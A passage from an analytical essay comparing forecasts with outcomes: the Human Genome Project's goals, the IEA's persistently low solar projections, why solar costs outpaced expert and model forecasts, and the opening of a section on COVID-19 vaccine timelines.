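The project exceeded its sequencing goal, which Oak Ridge National Laboratory gives as 95 per cent of the gene-containing part of the genome, but it fell short of what officials had sometimes promised. In 1998 NHGRI spoke of a "complete" sequence and explained that "finish" meant stretches with no missing letters. In June 2000 it described the ultimate goal as a sequence with no gaps.

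However, the exclusions were proposed years before 2003, so the consortium didn't invent them to meet its deadline. In their 1998 paper, the Sanger Centre and Washington University predicted that they could determine 90 to 95 per cent of the genome in long continuous stretches, and wrote that centromeres and similar regions "must be treated separately". The eventual 92 per cent fell within that range. The project also set its accuracy standard well before the finish, and made it stricter than the two laboratories had first proposed.

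For most uses that biologists had in mind, such as finding genes, the first reading is fairer. The missing regions turned out to contain few genes. The 2022 team identified 99 probable protein-coding genes in the new sequence, compared with roughly 20,000 in the whole genome. But anyone who had bet in 1990 on a sequence with every letter in place by 2005 would have lost. Both difficulty and priorities contributed to the later delay. In 2003 NHGRI decided that individual research projects should close the remaining gaps and that industrial-scale sequencing had "reached its natural conclusion".

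### The medical benefits

The project's supporters also promised better medicine. The 1990 plan said that the genome would help doctors understand and "eventually treat" many of the more than 4,000 genetic diseases. It set no date for this, so we can't tell whether the promise is late.

In February 2001 Collins and the geneticist Victor McKusick wrote in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that genetic prediction of disease risks and drug responses would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". They expected designer drugs based on genomic research to follow soon after.

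Researchers made quick progress on diseases caused by a single gene. They had found fewer than 100 human disease genes when the project began, and more than 1,400 by 2003. Common diseases were much harder. In *A genome story*, a review of the first ten years after the draft, Collins wrote that researchers had found hundreds of genetic variants linked to conditions such as diabetes and heart disease, but that most had only a weak effect individually. Even together, they left much of the inherited risk unexplained. In another article that year, he called the consequences for clinical medicine modest so far. Some commentators quoted in Discover's *The Human Genome at 10* (2010) complained that the project had produced fewer treatments than its promoters had advertised.

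Parts of the 2001 forecast have come true. Oncologists now routinely sequence some tumours to choose a drug, and doctors use genetic tests before prescribing certain medicines. But 25 years later, most patients still don't receive a genetic estimate of their risk of common diseases as part of ordinary care, which Collins and McKusick expected within about ten years. Laboratories could speed up sequencing by buying better machines and running them around the clock, but they had no similar way to speed up research into what thousands of genetic variants with weak effects do, or the clinical trials that any resulting drug would need.

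## Solar deployment against the International Energy Agency's projections

For about two decades, the International Energy Agency's main projections for solar photovoltaics, panels that turn sunlight directly into electricity, were much too low. Oil-importing countries set up the agency (IEA) after the 1973 oil crisis, and governments, utilities and investors use its projections to decide what to build. The IEA is solar power's best-known forecaster but had no part in building it, whereas the leaders of the Human Genome Project set their own deadline and could buy new machines to meet it.

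The argument is mostly about annual additions, the capacity of the panels installed each year. Capacity means output in full sun, measured in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt, but it runs day and night and produces roughly seven times as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of panels. When annual additions stay level, total capacity still grows by the same amount each year.

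### Why the projections were flat

For the annual *World Energy Outlook*, the agency's analysts use a computer model to project the energy system that would result from a fixed set of policies and assumptions about economic growth, fuel prices and technology costs. They don't try to predict what governments will do. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2024* has three scenarios. The central one, the Stated Policies Scenario, follows prevailing policies and market data to give "a sense of the energy sector's direction of travel today". The Announced Pledges Scenario assumes that governments meet their energy and climate targets in full and on time. The Net Zero Emissions scenario starts from the goal of net zero emissions by 2050 and maps a route to it.

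The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes the International Energy Agency's New Policies Scenario, its central scenario until 2018, as one in which governments renew their current policies as they expire. In the Current Policies Scenario, governments let those policies lapse. The central projections had nearly the same shape every year. The agency raised the starting point to match the latest data, then assumed that annual solar additions would stay at about that level for decades.

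Koomey thinks the agency projected flat annual additions because it treated policy as the main, and perhaps the only, driver of solar growth. In the 2017 edition, replacing lapsed policies with renewed ones nearly doubled the projected additions for 2040, and a scenario with more aggressive policies roughly doubled them again. If policy drives everything, a flat line makes some sense. A government that pays for five gigawatts of new panels a year under an unchanging programme will get five gigawatts a year. Growth in annual additions would require new policies, which the central scenario mostly leaves out.

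Koomey objects that solar had grown quickly for a decade under existing policies, so it is odd to assume that keeping those policies would stop the growth at once. Koomey's second objection is that panels would keep getting cheaper. Their price has historically fallen by 20 to 25 per cent with each doubling of the total ever produced. The world had about 500 GW of panels at the end of 2018, so adding 100 GW a year for 20 years would multiply the total by five, or 2.3 doublings. At Koomey's rates, that would make panels 40 to 49 per cent cheaper, and it is hard to see why annual installations would not then rise.

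He suspects that the IEA's model also contained fixed limits on how much wind and solar power a grid could take, like those he had found in a US government energy model in the 1990s. This is a guess, and he points out that such limits wouldn't explain why growth stopped in the first year of every projection.

### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, who studies electric vehicles at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the agency's outlooks against actual solar additions in a chart he first posted on Twitter in May 2017, according to Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017). The line for actual additions climbs steeply, while the lines for the outlooks branch off it and run almost level. The version described in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why does the IEA always underestimate solar energy's rapid growth* (2017) used 13 outlooks, the earliest from 2002. Hoekstra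 wrote that each had assumed the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

Hoekstra has since updated the chart, and others redraw it almost every year. Hannam (2026) reported in *Chart of the Day* that the chart also illustrates the argument of a new book on the agency's record.

The table gives some of the numbers used to draw the lines. The 2016 projection comes from ScienceAlert and the 2018 one from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The net-zero figure comes from pv magazine (2022), which did not name the scenario, but the figure is too high for any other scenario in that edition.

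| Projection | Annual solar additions projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 50 GW in 2016, levelling off and then declining from 2017 | about 75 GW in 2016 and 100 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 outlook, central scenario | a decline to 90 GW by 2035 | more than 600 GW in 2025 |
| 2022 outlook, net-zero scenario | 650 GW in 2030 | 605 to 698 GW in 2025, depending on who counted |

The International Energy Agency's 2018 outlook was the least accurate. By 2025, the world was adding more than six times as much solar capacity a year as the agency had projected for 2035.

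The chart makes the agency's projections look slightly worse than they were, because a flat line on it still represents growing solar capacity. In its 2018 outlook, the agency expected solar capacity to overtake that of every other source except gas by 2040, even in its least favourable scenario. The chance of 13 low projections in a row would be 1 in 8,192 if they were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low. But they were not independent, because the agency built each outlook on much the same method as the one before, and the projections cover overlapping years. They are closer to one mistake that the agency kept making after the evidence against it had arrived, which is arguably worse than 13 separate mistakes.

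The most thorough check of the agency's projections is by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland. They examined every outlook from 1993 to 2022 for a peer-reviewed article in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*, and summarised the results in pv magazine. The agency's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate, but its projections of wind and especially solar growth had been far too low, including in scenarios that assumed strong climate action. The researchers suggest that the agency's model projected too little solar because it had too few ways to use power produced at midday. For example, it seems to have included only large grid batteries and left out those in homes and cars.

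The three researchers have a stake in the argument. They advocate energy systems that run entirely on renewables, and their own solar projections are among the highest. But critics with other interests have found similar errors. Pielke, in *Hits and Misses*, uses their data to show that the agency once expected far more coal power than it does now, although it had cut that projection substantially by 2010.

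Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* describes an analysis in *Nature Energy* that compared solar's actual growth with projections by the agency and by Greenpeace. Both sets of projections were too low. Greenpeace campaigns for renewable energy, so the agency's supposed hostility to renewables can't be the full explanation.

### The defence that scenarios are not forecasts

The agency usually responds to the chart by saying that "None of the scenarios in the WEO are a forecast," as the pseudonymous blogger Cremieux quotes in *Predicting Solar* (2026). ERDA's fusion planners could have made the same defence, because Congress gave them less money than their plans assumed. But governments kept adopting new solar policies, so they usually did more than the agency's central scenario assumed.

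Stronger policies explain some of the gap between the agency's projections and actual deployment, but not most of it. The agency also published scenarios with much stronger policies, and solar outgrew those too. The aggressive-policy scenario in the 2018 outlook had about twice the central scenario's additions by 2040, or roughly 200 GW a year. The world passed that level in 2022. The 2022 net-zero scenario had additions of 650 GW in 2030. By most counts, the world approached or exceeded that in 2025, although governments had not adopted anything like net-zero policies. According to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026), the agency still expects present and announced policies to lead to 2.5°C to 2.9°C of warming.

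People also look to the scenarios for a forecast. De Vos and de Jager (2014), in *World Energy Outlook Underestimates Renewables*, accepted that the outlook isn't a prediction, but they called it the most authoritative exercise of its kind and argued that a yearly publication can be checked against events. When the agency brought back the Current Policies Scenario in 2025, readers immediately began to ask which scenario was most likely, as RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis* noted.

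The agency's separate *Renewables* reports are a better test, because they forecast what the agency says it expects to happen over the next five or six years. These forecasts were also too low. According to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*, the agency raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by another 25 per cent in 2021, after repeatedly raising its expectations over the previous decade. By 2022 its forecast for renewable growth was 76 per cent higher than two years earlier.

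Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as often as downwards, because if they can predict that next year's forecast will be higher, they should raise this year's now. Several large upward revisions in a row therefore suggest bias. One of these revisions is partly excusable, since nobody in 2020 could have known that Russia would invade Ukraine, causing a sharp rise in gas prices that made governments want more renewable power. However, the pattern of upward revisions began before the war.

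Cremieux also compared the agency's estimates with a simple alternative that took the installations so far in a year and used a trend rule to estimate the rest. Its average error was 21 per cent, about half that of the agency's estimates. He wrote the post under a one-hour limit and nobody has peer-reviewed it, so the exact ratio deserves some caution, but his conclusion fits the history of revisions.

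### How much solar the world installed in 2025

Estimates of the solar capacity added in 2025 differ by more than the entire market of a decade earlier because they use different counting methods. The agency put the year's additions at 605 GW, as pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026) reported in April. The trade association SolarPower Europe counted 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). The Photovoltaic Power Systems Programme (PVPS), a research network that operates under the agency's name but keeps its own statistics, counted 698 GW. The agency's total and the PVPS total can both be quoted as "the IEA's", although they differ by 93 GW.

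Units account for part of the disagreement. Panels produce direct current (DC), and an inverter converts it to the alternating current (AC) that grids carry. Developers usually install more panels than the inverter can handle at full output, because panels seldom reach it. A solar farm with 150 megawatts of panels and a 100-megawatt inverter can therefore be recorded as either 150 or 100 megawatts. pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026), a column by the PVPS programme, puts the ratio of panel to inverter capacity above 1.5 on large projects, and above 1.7 on those with batteries. PVPS estimates that differences in method can amount to several tens of gigawatts at the market's present size.

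Counts of China's solar additions in 2025 vary widely. The country's National Energy Administration reported more than 315 GW in AC terms, while the IEA counted close to 370 GW, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA*. SolarPower Europe counted 382 GW and PVPS up to 415 GW. The difference between the IEA and PVPS figures for China is about half of the gap between their world totals.

The rest comes largely from installations that nobody registers properly. PVPS could confirm only 608 GW, almost the same as the agency's total, and added 90 GW from expert estimates. In Pakistan, for example, households and businesses have bought huge numbers of cheap imported panels. The agency put the country's additions at around 10 GW, while PVPS estimated 14 GW. Counts also change as data come in. In September PVPS lowered its total to about 690 GW (Solarserver, *IEA-PVPS-Bericht*, 2026). The agency seems to have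 raised its total, since Cremieux gives 634 GW for 2025 when discussing its November figures.

The 605 GW figure is a cautious early count, 698 GW is an attempt to include everything in DC terms, and none of these totals is definitive. The growth rates agree better than the totals do, at 12 per cent for the agency and SolarPower Europe and 15 or 16 per cent for PVPS. It is safest to compare each figure only with others from the same series. Comparing the agency's April total for 2025 with SolarPower Europe's 2026 forecast of 612 GW would suggest that annual installations were still growing, when both organisations expect them to fall.

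### The fall in 2026

The agency's forecasts began to fall before the market did. In October 2025 it cut its forecast for renewable growth between 2025 and 2030 by 5 per cent, according to the IEA's *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds* (2025). RTÉ (2025) reported a reduction from 5,500 to 4,600 GW, which is 16 per cent, but the earlier figure also covered 2024. Solar accounted for more than 70 per cent of the cut. The agency lowered its forecast for US solar by almost 40 per cent because Congress had decided to end tax credits early and the administration had restricted projects on federal land. It also expected less growth in China.

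A policy change in China turned out to matter more. Until mid-2025, solar developers there received long-term fixed prices for their electricity. From June that year they had to compete in auctions, so they rushed to connect projects before the deadline and then slowed down. New Chinese solar installations in the first nine months of 2026 were 55 per cent lower than a year earlier, according to Infobae (2026), reporting on the agency's *Renewables 2026* of 6 November. In that report the agency expects additions of all renewables to fall by 11 per cent in 2026, to 733 GW. This would end a run of annual records, which Infobae puts at 21 years and the agency put at 23 in April.

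The forecasts below are for solar alone. BloombergNEF's figures come from pv magazine's *BloombergNEF forecasts 584 GW of solar installations in 2026* (2026), and SolarPower Europe's come from Renew Economy's *The solar age is firmly established* (2026). The others are in Cremieux's post.

| Forecast for 2026 | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarPower Europe, June | 664 GW | 612 GW | −8% |
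| BloombergNEF, October | 655 GW | 584 GW | −11% |
| IEA, November | 634 GW | 547 GW | −14% |
| Cremieux, November | 634 GW | 515 GW | −19% |
| Simple trend rule | 634 GW | 772 GW | +22% |

The trend rule is the only one that predicts growth. Professional analysts also overestimated, though by less. In early 2025 BloombergNEF expected 753 GW in 2026, 29 per cent more than it expects now.

Much of the fall is due to timing, since developers who hurried to finish in early 2025 had less left to build afterwards. On the agency's figures, installations would average about 590 GW a year across 2025 and 2026, still above the roughly 540 GW of 2024. But growth had been slowing before the rush ended. By SolarPower Europe's count, the market grew by 85 per cent in 2023, 32 per cent in 2024 and 12 per cent in 2025.

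Grids are part of the reason. Solar farms in the same region all produce most at midday, so each new one adds power when there is already plenty, and eventually the operator has to switch panels off or pay someone to take the electricity. Spain had 244 hours of negative prices in 2024, 494 in 2025 and 700 in the first half of 2026. Francesco La Camera, head of the International Renewable Energy Agency, said the main reason for the lack of a record in 2026 was that networks cannot carry all the power countries can generate, according to Daily Sabah's *World to add less clean energy capacity* (2026).

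Chinese manufacturers had prepared for much faster growth, so their factories can produce far more panels than the world installs. The agency calculates that more than 90 per cent of the country's makers of solar components are losing money and that over 70 have gone bankrupt since 2024. The causes include fierce competition and this excess capacity.

### Flat lines and trend lines

The agency published its 2026 outlook on 19 November, and its critics redrew the chart again. According to Cremieux, the outlook projects that the world will add about 600 GW of solar a year until 2040, slightly less than it added in 2025.

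The agency's electricity figures fit this. It projects that solar output will rise from 2,723 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 9,381 TWh in 2035 if governments carry out the policies they have announced. In 2025 each gigawatt (GW) of panels produced about 1.1 TWh. At that rate, the increase would require about 610 GW of additional capacity a year. If governments keep only the policies already in force, the agency projects output of 8,347 TWh in 2035, which would require about 515 GW a year.

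The agency's actual forecast for the next few years is also flat. In *Renewables 2026*, it expects 3,600 GW of new solar between 2026 and 2031, an average of 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). If 547 GW is added in 2026, the following five years would average about 610 GW, still less than was added in 2025. This undermines the defence that the flat lines are only an artefact of scenarios with fixed policies, because this forecast is what the agency expects to happen.

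For 2026, however, the flat line's 600 GW is much closer than the trend's 772 GW to every estimate in the table. Cremieux, a critic of the agency's projections, concedes this. His own estimate takes the 111 GW that China connected in the first nine months and extends it by the usual seasonal pattern, so it reflects a change in Chinese policy that a trend could not.

He also tried methods that looked more sophisticated. Counting planned projects worked fairly well in the United States, which keeps a register of every planned plant above one megawatt. It failed badly in Britain, where the planning database implied 17 GW of new solar in 2025 but developers built less than 1 GW. Developers there don't have to build the projects they have permission for.

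Another approach was to estimate the level at which solar would stop growing by fitting an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, to data from many countries. In 2015 the fit gave a ceiling of 6 per cent of electricity, in 2020 it gave 9 per cent, and now it gives 22 per cent. Each time, the leading country was already above the ceiling. Adding a fitted ceiling would have made ten-year forecasts four to seven times worse. Growth must stop at some level, but knowing this has not so far helped forecasters predict that level.

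Trend extrapolation has therefore overshot, at least for 2026, by between a quarter and a half, depending on which estimate proves right. That error is small compared with the 2018 outlook's, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because the trend rule was tested over one year and the outlook over seven. The overshoot still limits what solar's record proves. Solar was very early relative to the agency's central scenarios and early relative to its ambitious ones, but it did not beat every forecast that extended the curve, and in 2026 it is late relative to the trend.

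Forecasts of solar additions in 2030 differ enough to be worth checking against the outcome. SolarPower Europe expects 864 GW that year, and Cremieux's model gives between 780 and 940 GW. Lopez and his colleagues expected the market to reach 1,000 GW a year between 2025 and 2030. De l'Epine (2026), who manages the PVPS programme's market analysis, thinks it can't reach that size until Africa, Latin America and other regions become large markets. Based on his rule's past errors, Cremieux gives a 50% chance that additions in 2030 will be between 650 and 1,340 GW, and a 20% chance that they will be at or below the agency's 600 GW.

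## Why solar costs fell faster than models and experts expected

Solar power grew faster than projected largely because panels became so cheap, and forecasters misjudged the cost at least as badly as the growth. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) puts the cost of a solar module (a finished panel) at about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, both in 2013 dollars. From 1980 the price fell by about 10 per cent a year on average. A forecaster who assumed that this rate would continue would have been more accurate than most energy models and expert surveys, but would still have overestimated today's price.

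### Wright's law

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. For solar panels, Wright's law takes the form

C(X) = C₀ (X/X₀)⁻ᵇ

where X is the total capacity ever produced, C(X) is the cost per watt at that point, X₀ and C₀ are the starting values, and *b* sets how steeply the cost falls. Doubling X multiplies the cost by 2⁻ᵇ. The learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls at each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵇ. If *b* is 0.322, the learning rate is 20 per cent. The graph of cost against total production is called an experience curve.

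World solar capacity grew from about 40 GW at the end of 2010 to more than 2,800 GW in 2025, a 70-fold increase, or about 6.1 doublings. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, the cost should have fallen to 0.8⁶·¹, about a quarter of its 2010 level.

Module prices fell by about 95 per cent, from around $2 a watt in 2010 to around 10 cents in 2025. A fall that large over 6.1 doublings requires a learning rate of 39 per cent, far above Koomey's 20 to 25 per cent.

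The choice of years explains some of the gap. Shortages of raw materials had pushed prices up in the mid-2000s, so the 2010 price was probably still above the long-run curve. The 2025 price was probably below it, because most Chinese manufacturers were losing money. Wright's law describes costs, and prices can stay above or below costs for years. A higher learning rate would explain more of the gap, since a rate of 25 per cent over 6.1 doublings gives a fall of 83 per cent. The rest looks like a real acceleration, which a formula with a constant *b* can't produce.

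The formula also doesn't specify what to count. An analyst can fit one curve to the whole world or separate curves to regions and components. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of the electrolysers that make hydrogen from water, finds that such choices can change a projection significantly even when the learning rate stays the same.

### The loop between cost and deployment

Many of the models that inform climate policy include Wright's law, yet they projected expensive solar power. These integrated assessment models simulate how the world could meet a climate target at the lowest cost. In many of them, the cost of panels determines how many are installed, which in turn determines how far the cost falls. If a modeller assumes low deployment, cumulative installations double only a few times, so panels stay expensive and few are installed in the simulation.

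The world installed about 17 GW of solar in 2010. Had it added the same amount every year until 2020, the total would have reached 210 GW and, by a rough calculation, a 20 per cent learning rate would have cut costs by 41 per cent. The actual total was around 770 GW, which implies a cut of 61 per cent. A forecast of constant annual additions, like the International Energy Agency's, would therefore have missed a third of the expected fall in cost, and the higher cost would in turn have made the forecast look more reasonable.

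The loop can also run the other way. If panels get a little cheaper, the model installs more of them, which makes them cheaper still, and soon it is adding solar farms faster than anyone could build them. Modellers prevented this by limiting how fast deployment could grow and by setting floor costs, below which the price could never fall.

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collects 2,905 projections, from nine modelling teams, of how fast the cost of complete solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6 per cent a year, and none reached 6 per cent. Costs actually fell by 15 per cent a year, which over a decade comes to 80 per cent rather than the 23 per cent implied by the average projection.

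Low deployment can't be the whole explanation, because even if additions had stayed flat, a 20 per cent learning rate would have implied a fall of about 41 per cent. The right figure is somewhat lower, since complete systems include frames, wiring and labour, which have become cheaper more slowly than modules. Way and colleagues attribute much of the error to the limits and floors. Solar costs repeatedly fell below the floors, and the researchers know of no evidence that such floors exist.

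They also tested a version of Wright's law that gives a range of outcomes, and most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within its 95 per cent ranges. This test was easier than the one the energy models faced, because the researchers supplied the actual deployment figures. A forecast published in 2010 using plain Wright's law is fairer evidence. It came far closer to the 2020 cost of solar than any projection from the models or the International Energy Agency at the time.

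All 2,905 scenarios were wrong in the same direction, so their range of assumptions was too narrow. This is true even if they were projections rather than forecasts, as the agency says. *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 paper that compiles cost data for modellers, notes that many projections for solar and batteries are still too pessimistic.

### Asking experts

People who knew the industry well also underestimated how fast prices would fall. Curtright, Morgan and Keith (2008), in *Expert Assessments of Future Photovoltaic Technologies*, asked 18 specialists about future module prices. Their answers varied widely, but together they implied that some type of module would very likely cost $1.20 a watt by 2030. Ordinary silicon modules were cheaper than that by about 2012. Only seven of the 18 thought a price of 30 cents a watt by 2030 was more likely than not, and the market reached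 that price by about 2020.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked whether this was typical. They took surveys in which experts had given ranges for the future costs of six energy technologies. They then forecast the same costs with four statistical methods, based either on deployment or on the passage of time, using only data available at the starting date. Finally, they compared both sets of forecasts with actual costs in 2019.

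The statistical ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally too narrow. Kahneman and Tversky had found the same overconfidence in other fields. The statistical methods' central forecasts were also closer than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research centre involved in the study.

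The statistical methods were also too pessimistic, with central forecasts above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is that policies and markets changed across the whole energy sector, which no method based on earlier data could have anticipated. That also weakens the study as evidence, because six related technologies that benefited from the same policies in the same decade are closer to one or two cases than to six.

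Experts may also have had social reasons for caution. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz's *is solar power getting cheaper* that they "risk getting laughed out of the room" for predicting an 80 per cent fall in ten years. They may do better when asked about a technology's characteristics instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method, close to reference class forecasting, that asks experts how complex a technology is and how much each unit needs customising, then uses their answers to find similar technologies and look up their learning rates. When its developers tested it on solar and wind, most of the projected range overlapped with actual costs.

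### How wrong a simple trend can be

Farmer and Lafond ignored production altogether. They assumed that a technology's cost falls by a typical percentage each year, a generalised form of Moore's law for computer chips, with random shocks on top. In symbols,

log C(t) = log C(t − 1) + *μ* + *n*(t)

where *μ* is the average yearly change and *n*(t) is the shock in year t. Each year starts from the cost the last shock left behind, so shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates *μ* from *m* yearly changes and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/*m*. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from having misjudged *μ*, and it shrinks with more data.

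Farmer and Lafond tested their forecasting method by using it to forecast the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and plastics to Japanese beer, from many points in the past. Each forecast used only about six years of data, and some looked 20 years ahead. The simple version of the method underestimated the squared errors by about half, because a year of fast progress tends to be followed by another. Once they allowed for that, the predicted errors matched the actual ones well across nearly 6,400 forecasts.

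Two other results help in judging how unusual solar is. Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable, and DNA sequencing was both the fastest to improve and the least predictable. Over long periods, technologies typically progressed slightly slower than their own past trends, even though energy models' forecasts were easy to beat.

For solar modules, Farmer and Lafond started from the 2013 price of $0.82 a watt and assumed a fall of about 10 per cent a year. Their central forecast for 2025 is about 25 cents in 2013 dollars, with a 95 per cent range from 5 cents to $1.23. The actual 2025 price was about 10 cents, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars, which is near the bottom of that range. Under their formula, a price that low had only about a one in fifteen chance. On the central trend, modules would have reached it in about 2037.

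Solar was about 12 years ahead of even the simplest trend, though still within the forecast range. That range spanned a factor of 25, which reflected the uncertainty but gave planners little help in choosing what to build.

A more serious limitation of the method is that its error bands describe only technologies already known to be improving. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. In 1960, when solar and nuclear each had only a few years of data, the method could not have identified solar as the better bet. It also cannot forecast the cost of fusion power, because nobody has sold any.

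### Whether experience causes the fall

A steady experience curve doesn't prove that making more panels makes them cheaper. Research might cut costs regardless of production, and cheaper panels attract more buyers, so falling costs could be causing the growth in production.

These explanations are hard to separate. Even if experience had no effect and research made panels 10 per cent cheaper every year, plotting cost against total production could still give a perfectly smooth experience curve. It would do so if production grew by 44 per cent a year, the rate at which Way and colleagues found that solar energy had grown over 30 years. The curve would have *b* = ln(1/0.9) / ln(1.44), or about 0.29, which is a learning rate of 18 per cent, close to the one usually credited to experience.

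Past data don't settle the matter either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey et al., 2017) compared forecasts based on production with forecasts based only on time. In the vast majority of cases, both forecasts were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Way and colleagues largely accept the objection. They write that experience doesn't directly cause costs to drop, but goes along with things that do, such as research and effort, and is easier to measure. They also repeated their analysis assuming that costs fall at a fixed rate over time, and reached similar conclusions. This is a good answer for a forecaster as long as production keeps growing at its usual pace, but a weaker one for a government deciding whether to subsidise panels, because it needs to know whether the subsidy will make them cheaper.

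### The targets of the 1970s

Solar costs fell more slowly than forecasts in the 1970s predicted. In 1975 the US government set up a programme at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California to produce modules for 50 cents a watt, in 1975 dollars, by the mid-1980s, a deadline later set at 1986.

The target of fifty cents in 1975 dollars is about $2.20 in 2013 dollars. Extending Farmer and Lafond's average rate of decline back from 2013 gives a 1986 price of about $12, more than five times the target. Module prices did not reach the target until about 2010, 24 years late.

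Like the fusion plans of the same period, the target came with conditions. It assumed that American factories would produce 500 megawatts of modules a year, but in 1986 the whole world produced less than 30. Federal spending on photovoltaic research had fallen by more than half in the early 1980s, as the energy crisis eased. Wright's law would predict expensive panels when so few were made. But when world production passed 500 megawatts a year in about 2002, modules still cost roughly twice the target after inflation. The planners had overestimated both funding and the effect of scale.

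President Carter set a broader goal in June 1979, when he dedicated solar water heaters on the White House roof. He wanted the United States to get 20 per cent of its energy from the sun by 2000, counting wind, hydropower and plant matter as solar. In 2000 these sources supplied about 6 per cent, roughly the same share as in 1979, nearly all of it from dams and from burning wood and other plant matter. The share is still well below 20 per cent.

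Both were plans announced by officials who wanted money to carry them out. The low forecasts after 2000 came mostly from outsiders who had no product to promote. Over the whole period, the price of modules fell by an average of about 10 per cent a year, with interruptions. Planners in the 1970s wanted costs to fall much faster than that, and modellers in 2010 expected them to fall much more slowly, so expectations changed far more than the trend did. A critic in 1990 could have used solar's record to put it in the same class as fusion.

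### Prices below cost

Jäger-Waldau (2026) reports in *Snapshot of photovoltaics*, a yearly review from the European Commission's research centre, that manufacturers could make 1,635 GW of modules a year at the end of 2025. He estimates that they made about 878 GW of cells and thin-film modules that year, and says production is expected to stagnate or fall by up to 16 per cent in 2026. Some of the idle factories are old and probably can't compete, but the modern factories alone can make far more than the world buys.

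This glut has made solar power cheaper for buyers. Investment in solar systems fell by 11.5 per cent in 2025 while new capacity rose by 15 per cent, so average spending per watt fell by about 23 per cent. By the end of the year, electricity from new solar farms with fixed panels cost an average of about $36 per megawatt-hour over the life of the plant, and less than $30 in China.

Some of the recent fall in solar prices came from manufacturers selling at a loss rather than from learning. Module prices of around 10 cents a watt are below most Chinese manufacturers' costs. As more companies close, the survivors will probably be able to charge more. Solar prices have risen before, in the mid-2000s and again in 2021, when the cost of polysilicon soared. A rise now would not mean that learning had stopped.

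However, the glut alone doesn't explain why solar prices fell ahead of forecast. Even if module prices doubled from their 2025 level, they would be about 14 cents in 2013 dollars, below the 22 cents that Farmer and Lafond's central trend gives for 2026.

The slower market may also help to show what makes costs fall. The world had 2,953 GW of panels at the end of 2025. If it adds 600 GW a year, the total will double in about five years and double again in another ten. If costs follow Wright's law with a 20 per cent learning rate, they will be about 20 per cent lower by the end of 2030. If they instead fall by 10 per cent a year regardless of production, they will be 41 per cent lower. Losses and bankruptcies will distort prices for a few years, so manufacturers' actual costs will be the better measure.

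## COVID-19 vaccines against the forecasts of 2020

On 11 December 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised a COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use, 11 months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. Several groups had forecast that year when a vaccine would arrive, and almost all of them expected it later. They gave dates or probabilities in answer to precisely worded questions, so they can't say, as the International Energy Agency could of its solar scenarios, that these were never forecasts. Some forecast when the first vaccine would be authorised and others when there would be enough doses for millions of people, so their errors should be scored separately.

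### From sequence to authorisation

| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the sequence | 0 |
| 16 March | First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 65 |
| 27 July | Moderna and Pfizer begin their large efficacy trials | 198 |
| 9 November | Pfizer announces that its vaccine is more than 90% effective | 303 |
| 2 December | Britain authorises Pfizer's vaccine | 326 |
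| 11 December | The United States authorises it | 335 |
| 21 December | The European Union grants it a conditional licence | 345 |

Vaccines normally take far longer to develop than the COVID-19 vaccines did. *Fighting the War Against COVID-19 via Cell-Based Regenerative Medicine* puts the average at more than 10 years, and even the accelerated Ebola vaccine took five. A 2013 study by Pronker and colleagues found an average of 10.7 years from the start of laboratory and animal work, with only about 6 per cent of projects reaching the market. Decades of attempts have not produced an HIV vaccine.

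The mumps vaccine is usually cited as the fastest developed before 2020. In 1963 Maurice Hilleman, a scientist at the drug company Merck, took a throat swab from his daughter, who had mumps, and grew the virus from it. US regulators licensed the resulting vaccine at the end of 1967, nearly five years later.

### What shortened the work

When COVID-19 appeared, researchers already knew from studying related coronaviruses that the best target was the spike protein on the virus's surface. Those coronaviruses had caused the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003 and the MERS outbreak of 2012, as *Bioethical Implications in Vaccine Development* recounts. In 2017, scientists who studied them published a way to hold the protein in the shape it has before the virus enters a cell, which leads the body to make better antibodies. Pfizer and Moderna both used this technique in their vaccines.

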